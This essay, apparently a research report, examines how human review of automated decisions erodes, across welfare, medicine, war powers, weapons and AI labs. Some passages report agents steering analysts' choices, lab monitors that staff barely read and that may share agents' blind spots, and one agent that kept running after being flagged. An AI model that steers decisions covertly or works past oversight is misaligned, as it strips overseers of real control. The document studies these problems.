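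KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position on 77 percent of the choices. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts already had a view and the agent disagreed, they changed it 60 percent of the time.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent figure. It suggests that whoever controls the intermediate steps can largely determine a decision that a human formally makes at the end.

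The trial is limited because it used one task with invented data, the analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. But agents that aren't told to take sides still aren't neutral. In a separate check, one such agent picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If every officer in a welfare agency used the same program, its preferences could push thousands of decisions in the same direction, and an inspector looking for mistakes would find none.

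Taking the agent away would also have drawbacks. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. Analysts who used AI also finished faster.

Software can influence a reviewer even more by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies review less than 0.01 percent of what the companies' internal agents do, usually after other AI systems have sorted it. A welfare officer who sees only the files that a program marks as doubtful cannot correct mistakes in the files it marks as clear.

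### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who rarely does the work alone may lose the ability to notice when the machine is wrong. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 percent of the time a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

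Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 software developers completed a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who had AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and those who worked without it averaged 67 percent. Because the trial tested learning, it is more relevant to officers who join the welfare agency after the program arrives and never learn to decide a case without it. It provides little evidence about whether experts lose old skills.

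### Taking the blame

Even a skilled officer who spots a mistake may have good reasons to sign anyway. Officers who reject a correct draft take the blame alone, but if they approve a wrong one, they can point out that the program was wrong too.

Suppose the agency blames officers three times as heavily for wrongly rejecting a draft as for wrongly approving one. An officer who wants to minimise blame will then reject a draft only when at least 75 percent sure that it is wrong, the point at which approving and rejecting carry equal expected blame (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). Officers will therefore sign many refusals that they think are probably mistaken.

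Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When AI had missed it too, 50 percent sided with the patient, compared with 73 percent when AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The participants had some reason to be harsher in the second case, since the radiologist had been warned. But a doctor who learns of such results has a reason to follow the software even when it seems wrong.

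Employers can also pressure staff to follow an algorithm. In November 2023 STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length an algorithm predicted, and that those who didn't risked discipline. The company said it used the tool only as a guide and did not base coverage decisions on it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

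The number of times reviewers overrule the machine depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on how many of its mistakes they catch. Counting overrulings is therefore an imperfect check for rubber-stamping, though it is the obvious one. For example, two welfare agencies might each handle 10,000 cases and have officers who never reject a correct draft.

| | Good program, attentive officers | Poor program, inattentive officers |
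|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share that officers catch | 90 percent | 9 percent |
| Drafts overruled | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 20 | 1,820 |

Both agencies report an override rate of 1.8 percent, but the second makes 91 times as many wrong decisions.

Radiologists at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, rarely overruled the software they used to look for blood clots in the lungs. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that the software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8 percent of 32,501 scans. Specialists examined the disagreements and found the radiologist right in 88.7 percent of them, according to RT Magazine. The radiologists found 483 clots the software had missed, about one for every 67 scans. An auditor who knew only that they overruled the software about 2 percent of the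 time might have accused them of rubber-stamping. The specialists examined disagreements, so these figures probably don't count clots that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied similar software at another large health system, using 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software reported in the first year and 12 percent in the second. Over the same period, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while patients' death rates stayed roughly the same. The researchers conclude that the fall in rejections could reflect either erosion of human review through automation bias or radiologists learning when the software was reliable.

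They also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the software's alerts, as a rough measure of attention. The radiologists who did this least agreed with the software's positive findings 81 percent of the time, as did those who did it most. The researchers think the first group was bypassing the alerts and the second was checking them. An auditor needs to know the right answers independently to tell such groups apart, either from specialists like Northwell's or from a seeded-error test, which plants known mistakes among real cases.

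### Can a human reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people do badly. An agency can then point to the reviewer to defend a tool that is too unreliable to run alone. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame for a choice that senior officials made. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The agency's case would then go to public review.

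*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) adds that a system can do harm while working exactly as designed. By the time a reviewer sees an output, someone has already decided what the system should optimise and which data it should use, so an officer could correct every error in the drafts without changing those decisions.

Green's argument, however, depends on what the agency would do if human review weren't required. The requirement does harm if the agency would otherwise abandon or improve the tool, because it makes a bad tool acceptable. But if the agency would otherwise run the same tool with no reviewer, as Australian officials did when they removed human checks from Robodebt, even weak review may be better than none. Which is more likely depends on the agency's budget and politics, and nobody seems to have good evidence on how often each happens.

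The evidence on reviewers is also less bleak than Green's argument suggests. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score generated by a computer program. For a time, a technical fault made the program show wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These staff also had information from the call and from county records. Northwell's radiologists likewise had the scan as well as the software's result, whereas a Cigna doctor who signed a batch of unopened files had nothing to compare with the program's output.

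Expertise helps too, but using it takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science did the same hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. An agency that judges its officers by the number of cases they close would penalise them for working this carefully.

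All of this becomes harder as software improves, because people struggle to stay alert for rare mistakes. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* therefore proposes reserving certain stages of the work for humans, however capable the AI becomes, instead of relying on them to catch errors at the end. In the welfare agency, an officer might have to write an assessment of the applicant's efforts to find work before the program could draft anything.

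Agarwal and colleagues calculate that unless radiologists learn to combine the software's predictions with their own judgment properly, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist alone or to the software alone. A welfare agency that divided its cases this way could give its officers far more time for difficult files, but the invented statute would forbid it because it requires an officer to decide every case.

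## Do reserved decisions hold where no court enforces them?

A welfare applicant whose file nobody read can at least sue. There is rarely anyone who can sue over decisions about going to war, using weapons or building more powerful AI, so the rules that reserve these decisions for humans depend mostly on politics or voluntary promises.

### Congress and the meaning of "hostilities"

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. After Vietnam, Congress tried to protect that power by passing the War Powers Resolution of 1973 over President Richard Nixon's veto. A president who sends armed forces into hostilities without approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress votes to continue the operation, the president must end it within 60 days, or 90 if the troops need longer to withdraw safely. But the Resolution does not define "hostilities".

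President Barack Obama relied on that gap in 2011. American forces began bombing Libya in March, and the 60 days ran out in May. By then NATO was in command, and the United States mainly supplied refuelling and intelligence, although its aircraft and drones still carried out some strikes. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate that this did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department had reportedly advised Obama that the deadline did apply.

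The argument was new. When NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, President Bill Clinton's lawyers argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it, not that the danger was too low for the Resolution to apply.

The Trump administration took Koh's argument further. In September 2025 it began sinking boats that it accused of carrying drugs from Latin America. Blane (2025) counts 20 strikes and 80 casualties by 13 November, ten days after the 60-day limit. The administration argues that the Resolution covers only operations that endanger US service members. An official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* said that most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hurt any American. The official also cited legal opinions from the Reagan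 and Clinton administrations, according to Roll Call (2025).

Koh had combined four factors, while the 2025 argument rested mainly on the danger to Americans. On that reading, Congress's role shrinks as weapons improve. The 60-day limit applies if a president needs pilots over the target, but not if drones can do the same damage. With fully autonomous weapons, even more operations would fall outside the limit, although Congress has not amended it.

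The reading also reverses the effect of Congress doing nothing. An operation that counts as hostilities has to end unless Congress approves it, but one that doesn't can continue unless Congress passes a law to stop it, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep the operation going. In October 2025 a resolution to stop the boat strikes failed in the Senate by 48 votes to 51, so it never reached the president.

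The administration's reading has some support in the law's history. Congress passed the Resolution to prevent another drawn-out, undeclared conflict like Vietnam, according to the Daily Herald. That war was so divisive at home largely because so many Americans died there. But the Resolution's text has no casualty threshold. The administration also described the strikes as part of an armed conflict, which is the legal term for a war. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, points out that the administration was therefore claiming to be in a war without hostilities. Finucane's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* calls the argument "incorrect and dangerous".

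No court has decided who is right. Members of Congress sued over Serbia and again over Libya, and federal courts dismissed both cases because the legislators lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. In the Serbia case, the judges reasoned that Congress had political means to stop a war and had not used them.

Remote weapons only partly explain Congress's loss of control. Presidents were already acting without Congress before drones gave them a better argument for it. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, traces presidents' broad view of their own war powers back to the Korean War. Trump also began sustained strikes on Iran in February 2026 without authorisation from Congress, even though Iran could hit back at American forces.

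### Germany's parliament and its army

Germany's equivalent rule is stricter, although the Basic Law does not expressly require parliament to approve military operations abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived that requirement from the constitution as a whole in 1994. The government must obtain the Bundestag's consent for every armed deployment, normally in advance. In an emergency it may act first, but it must then seek consent without delay, and the Bundestag can order the troops home. A 2005 statute sets out the procedure.

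The court has twice ruled on operations that involved little or no fighting. In 2003, German soldiers flew in unarmed NATO surveillance planes over Turkey during the Iraq war. The government argued that the flights were routine. The court held in 2008 that the Bundestag should have voted, because there was concrete reason to expect that the crews would become involved in armed operations. It added that judges should interpret the rule in parliament's favour when in doubt.

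In the second case, German military aircraft carrying armed soldiers evacuated civilians from Libya in February 2011, and nobody fired a shot. In 2015 the court held that this was an armed deployment and that the rule covers any such deployment abroad, whether or not it resembles a war. The government had still acted lawfully, because the evacuation was urgent and ended before the Bundestag could have voted. American lawyers, by contrast, decided in 2011 that months of bombing were not hostilities.

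The two countries differ mainly in who can go to court. In Germany, a parliamentary group can sue the government for bypassing the Bundestag, and opposition parties brought both cases. When American legislators sue, the courts leave the dispute to Congress, where the president's party may not want to vote against the president.

The German rule has limits too. The Bundestag has approved practically every deployment governments have requested, so the rule guarantees a public debate more than a real chance of refusal. It also applies only when soldiers are involved in an armed operation. That should cover a drone pilot working from a base in Germany, because the court's test is involvement, not danger. A weapon that chose its own targets with no soldier operating it would be a harder case, which the court has not had to decide.

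### Human control of nuclear and autonomous weapons

Congress and the Bundestag are supposed to decide whether to fight. Other rules require a person, not a machine, to decide whether to use a particular weapon.

| Rule | Key words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision | Statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty |
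| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Internal order, which the Pentagon can rewrite |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Draft wording on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | None unless states adopt a treaty and join it |

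The nuclear statute requires people to act when the military carries out a president's decision, but it doesn't regulate how the president reaches one. Software could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and rank the possible responses, and the president might have only a few minutes to choose. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the decision as well, but this was only executive policy. Congress did not pass a 2023 bill that would have barred federal funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

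President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, made their statement at a meeting in Lima. It was the first time China had taken this position jointly with the United States. The two governments did not sign a treaty or agree on a way to check each other's systems, and such checks would be very hard to do without revealing military secrets.

There is no public evidence that either country has broken the rule, and both have good reason to keep it, since no leader wants software to be able to start a nuclear war on its own. The rule can therefore last without a court, much as laws against homicide last without entrenchment. The pressure to automate is greater on the steps before the decision, because a government that fears a surprise attack will want faster warnings and recommendations.

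Militaries have much stronger reasons to automate conventional weapons than nuclear ones. An autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and one soldier can launch many of them. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, allows such weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also requires that the weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." American diplomats say that "appropriate" is a flexible term and does not require a person to control the weapon manually. A commander who decides to release a drone over an area may have exercised enough judgment, even if the drone then picks the target.

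Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive and, until 2029, to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves. But Congress has not required the Pentagon to keep the directive, so the Pentagon could withdraw it and tell the committees only afterwards.

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. The UN talks on them take place under a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons. In 2019 its member states agreed on non-binding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They later gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to work out elements of a new instrument. Because the group decides by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block a binding text on its own.

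### Anthropic's two limits

American law allows autonomous weapons, so a supplier that wants a stricter rule has to put it in a contract. Anthropic tried this with its model Claude.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used its model, so the Pentagon could have broken them without the company finding out.

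In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

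On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a different court.

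In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government also weakened its own case when, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

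The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

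The second statute, from 2018, does not mention an adversary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot alter a model the military is already running, but it decides through training how each new version will behave. The majority held that the Pentagon cannot be expected to use old versions forever. The judges also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

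Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as aimed at deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not at an honest company that openly enforces the limits in its contract. CCIA, a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If the majority is right, a supplier that insists on keeping humans in charge of a weapon risks losing far more than that one contract.

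On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in place in November.

A final victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so it can buy from a company that asks for fewer or weaker limits. The limits could last only if every capable supplier insisted on them, or if Congress made them law.

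The government also has a serious argument that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. Hegseth more bluntly accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, though a Pentagon official testified that the company had offered to consider exceptions by telephone. Still, voters cannot remove Anthropic's directors. If the point of reserving a decision for humans is public accountability, a legislature has a much better claim than a company to choose which decisions to reserve.

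### What AI companies keep for people

AI companies also make decisions that could affect everyone, such as whether to train a much more capable model or release one that might be dangerous. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research examined how far the leading companies have passed such decisions to AI agents.

They found that people still make the most important decisions. Executives, chief scientists and safety committees approve or reject major training runs and releases, and people set the general direction of research. But much of the work below that level has moved to AI. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In one recent project, agents designed every experiment and a human set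 only the direction.

People directly check very little of agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total at 50 to 100 million transcripts, so staff read roughly one in every one to two million. This low share is less worrying because the monitors first screen nearly everything on the company's most-used platform, and staff see the cases that look worst. But the monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check. Staff can also be slow to act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours.

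The companies have a strong incentive to remove people from more of the process. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions waiting for human input. As other steps get faster, each remaining human approval accounts for a larger share of the delay, and a company that keeps the approvals may fall behind one that doesn't. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will be able to develop its own successors without people.

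None of the companies has published a list of the decisions it will always keep for people. Anthropic came closest in November 2026, when it wrote in a document for its stock market listing that it was considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions", without specifying which. Apollo tests AI systems for these companies, so it has a professional interest in more testing, but its main findings come from figures the companies published themselves.

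The companies' own policies mostly name who makes decisions without barring those people from handing the decisions to an AI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has given release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a release over safety concerns. These rules determine who decides, but not how much of the assessment an AI may write beforehand. The companies can change them, too. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

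### What could make the promises binding

A company could make such a promise firmer by giving someone outside its management the power to defend it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The trustees can't make release decisions themselves, but they could choose directors who would refuse to hand those decisions over. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore entrenched against an ordinary majority, but investors may well form a supermajority if human approval is causing the company to lose its lead.

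When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for not opposing the plan. A safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This is a real reserved power, because a named body holds it and officials outside the company have the terms in writing. But the committee doesn't have to approve each release.

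A company could go further and write the reserved decisions into its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law already requires every director to be a "natural person", which reserves that role for humans. A charter could add that only the board may approve the largest training runs, and that changing this rule takes 80 percent of the shareholders' votes. Under Delaware law, the 80 percent requirement could itself be changed only by an 80 percent vote, a double entrenchment that Hungary's four-fifths rule lacked. After the *Moelis* dispute, a charter is also the safest place to restrict a board's powers.

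A charter also has weak points. A company can sometimes escape a protected provision by merging into another company with a different charter, unless the provision expressly covers mergers. The law also lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, who may have had an AI write them. The board would then approve the training run the way Cigna's doctors signed rejections, without breaking the charter. In a public benefit corporation, the legal form both companies use, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

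A statute can let a public official enforce a company's promise to reserve decisions for humans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company listed its reserved decisions in that framework, breaking the promise would be unlawful, but the law does not require such a list. The company could also remove the list at any time, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

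A legislature could close that gap by specifying the reserved decisions itself, as California did for health insurers. It could require a person to approve any release of a model above a certain capability and let a regulator block a release that nobody had properly reviewed. Pistillo and colleagues found that existing and proposed laws mostly do not even require companies to disclose how much they have delegated.

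## Which legal tools work against gradual erosion itself?

A legislature can reserve a decision for humans, and most of that protection can still be lost without anyone breaking the law. Courts usually judge one step at a time. Germany's constitutional court did this with wiretapping in 1970, and the US Supreme Court judged two delegations separately in *Consumers' Research*. By the time the combined effect is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early steps, as the pension fund found in Delaware.

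Suppose the welfare agency's officers decide 10,000 cases a month. Over ten years the legislature adds five exceptions, and each lets software decide 15 percent of the cases the officers still have. Their monthly caseload falls to 8,500, then 7,225, 6,141, 5,220 and finally 4,437, about 44 percent of the original (0.85^5 ≈ 0.44). Each exception also removes fewer cases than the one before, from 1,500 for the first to 783 for the fifth, so the exception that takes the officers below half of their original caseload is the easiest to defend as minor.

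### Counting the total

The legislature could set a floor by requiring, for example, that officers always decide at least 70 percent of the cases they decided in a base year. The third exception would breach this floor because it leaves them with 61 percent, and a court would only have to compare the two numbers to find the breach.

German lawyers have tried to develop such a count for surveillance. In March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled a law that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months, because its rules on data security and on the use of the records were too weak. The judges accepted that such storage could be constitutional. But they added that the state may not record everything citizens do, and that storing these records leaves much less room for other blanket collections. The law professor Alexander Roßnagel concluded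 that parliament must add up existing surveillance before it authorises more. He called this an *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung*, or overall surveillance account.

The idea has led to more research than actual limits on surveillance. In 2015 parliament passed a new storage law without any such account, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice found that the law breached EU rules. The German court does not appear to have struck down any law because of the total alone. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg published a pilot in 2022 that counted how often authorities used various powers and weighted each by how intrusive it was. Two federal ministries commissioned a fuller study from the institute in 2024. The coalition that took office the next year nevertheless agreed to make companies store internet addresses for three months.

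Choosing a unit is difficult because someone has to decide how many database searches count as much as bugging one home. Welfare decisions are easier to count, but an agency could meet a 70 percent floor by leaving the simple cases to its officers and giving the hard ones to software. The floor would therefore need separate counts for the most serious decisions, such as stopping someone's entire income. It also would not stop officers from signing all their cases without reading them.

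### Rules against going backwards

A **non-regression rule** forbids lawmakers from reducing protection below its present level. In the EU, the leading case is *Repubblika* (2021), in which a Maltese civil society group challenged the prime minister's role in appointing judges. The Court of Justice held that a member state may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, particularly judicial independence. Malta still won, because its 2016 reform had made appointments more independent than they were when it joined the EU. Three months later the court relied on the same rule in a judgment against Poland's disciplinary system for judges.

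The rule could help keep court judgments in human hands if replacing judges with software weakened judicial independence. It probably wouldn't protect a welfare officer, who isn't independent of the government.

EU employment directives contain weaker clauses, and one of them failed to stop a clear case of gradual erosion. German law let employers hire older workers on fixed-term contracts without giving a reason, and the minimum age for this fell from 60 to 58 and then to 52. An EU directive barred member states from using its implementation as a reason to reduce workers' protection. In *Mangold* (2005), the Court of Justice held that Germany had not broken this clause, because it had lowered the age to create jobs, not to implement the directive. The court ruled against the German law on grounds of age discrimination instead.

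Belgium's version is stronger. Its constitution guarantees social rights and a healthy environment, and courts have derived a **standstill duty** from these guarantees: lawmakers may not significantly reduce protection without a good public reason. In September 2025 the Constitutional Court suspended a Brussels law that delayed the next stage of a low-emission zone by two years. The EU delayed the human oversight duty in its AI Act by a similar period, but it had no comparable standstill duty that required it to justify the delay to a court.

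The word "significantly" leaves a gap, because a court that compares each new law only with the one before it might allow five cuts of 15 percent in a row. Comparing each law with the original level would close the gap, but lawmakers could then find it very hard to correct a rule that was too strict from the start.

A non-regression rule also binds only those who make lower-ranking law. French environmental law has had such a rule since 2016. In 2017 France's highest administrative court used it to annul part of a decree that exempted smaller motor-sport tracks and leisure parks from environmental assessment. But the rule is in an ordinary statute, so in 2020 it did not stop parliament from letting sugar-beet growers go back to banned insecticides.

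A government could also argue that automation is not a step backwards if the software is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The rule would therefore have to protect the human decision itself, not just "the level of protection".

### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Counting exceptions and comparing laws can't show whether the officer who signs a decision actually made it. The agency has nearly all the evidence about that and the applicant has almost none, so Colorado has shifted the burden of proof.

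Its automated decisions statute, SB 26-189, applies where software "materially influences" a decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November to clarify those words. The state presumes material influence if the software produced a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information. Relevant evidence also includes whether that person had the necessary expertise, the authority to conduct their own review and "the time reasonably necessary" for it, which a company that gave its staff 29 seconds per file would struggle to show.

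In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two versions that the attorney general's office had considered. Under the stricter one, a score counted unless its effect was trivial, even if other factors mattered more. Under the other, a company could disregard a score if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, expected companies to find the second version easier to satisfy. The office chose that version for its October draft.

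Under the stricter version, the presumption could also have been rebutted by evidence that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. This would have rewarded a useful habit. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts mostly heard the agent's view before forming their own, and they usually agreed with it.

Business groups objected to the presumption itself. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption treats correlation as causation. The October draft applied the presumption only if the decision was consistent with the output, so a reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate program would trigger it. The objection has some merit, because if an officer and a program each get 95 percent of yes-or-no cases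 right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree about 90 percent of the time without influencing each other (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905).

The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, seems to have dropped that condition. The presumption now covers more decisions, but a decision that went against the program's output counts as evidence for the company. A careful reviewer who agrees with the program can still rebut the presumption by documenting the review. The main burden on business is record-keeping. A company that can't rebut the presumption can still use the software, but it must provide the notices and human review that the statute requires, and AI "may not assist" in that review.

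CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's privacy regulations do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. That is a sensible description of real review, but it lacks Colorado's presumption against a company whose reviewer saw the score. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted Colorado's rules to be even stronger.

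The presumption has a large gap because the statute excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, draft, route or present information for human review. The presumption would cover a program that recommends refusing a benefit, but it might not cover one that only summarises the file, even if the summary leaves out the applicant's best evidence.

Nobody knows yet how well the presumption works, because the statute is not in force. According to Staney, a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's challenge. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) adds that the rules specify when companies may decline a request for human review.

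### Making the reviewer look somewhere else

A law can also require reviewers to find support for a decision outside the program. California came close to requiring this for dismissals, but weakened the duty as the bills developed.

SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required the reviewer to compile and review other relevant information "not used by" the system, according to the California Legislature. An earlier version of its successor, SB 947, required "an independent investigation", as quoted in an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law has neither requirement, so the reviewer may rely on the system's own data.

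SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in about a year. A lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. The system tracked, among other things, how long a worker's scanner sat idle. Suppose a log shows 40 idle minutes because the conveyor belt had broken down. A reviewer who only rereads the log can catch an error in the arithmetic or a record attached to the wrong person, but would have to ask somebody to learn about the breakdown.

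The duty to corroborate would work much better if it required at least one source the program had not used. Even then, an employer could satisfy it with a line from a personnel file. A reviewer who sets out to corroborate a score will also tend to look for supporting evidence. A duty to record the best evidence against the output would counter that tendency.

### Planting mistakes to see who notices

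In a **seeded-error test**, the agency or an auditor mixes files with known errors into the real ones, counts how many of the errors the officers correct, and removes the planted files before they take effect.

Other fields have long used such tests. Pistillo and colleagues point to American airports, where the Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples without being told the correct results, which the testing body already knows, and they face sanctions if they refuse. A laboratory that secretly sends its test samples to another laboratory can lose its licence.

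These tests have shown two problems. People work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. In a 1985 study, the US Centers for Disease Control sent 13 laboratories drug-test samples disguised as ordinary patients' samples, and the laboratories did much worse on these than on samples they knew were tests. A good score on one part of a system can also hide the failure of the whole. In 2015, years after airports had adopted the projected images, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts.

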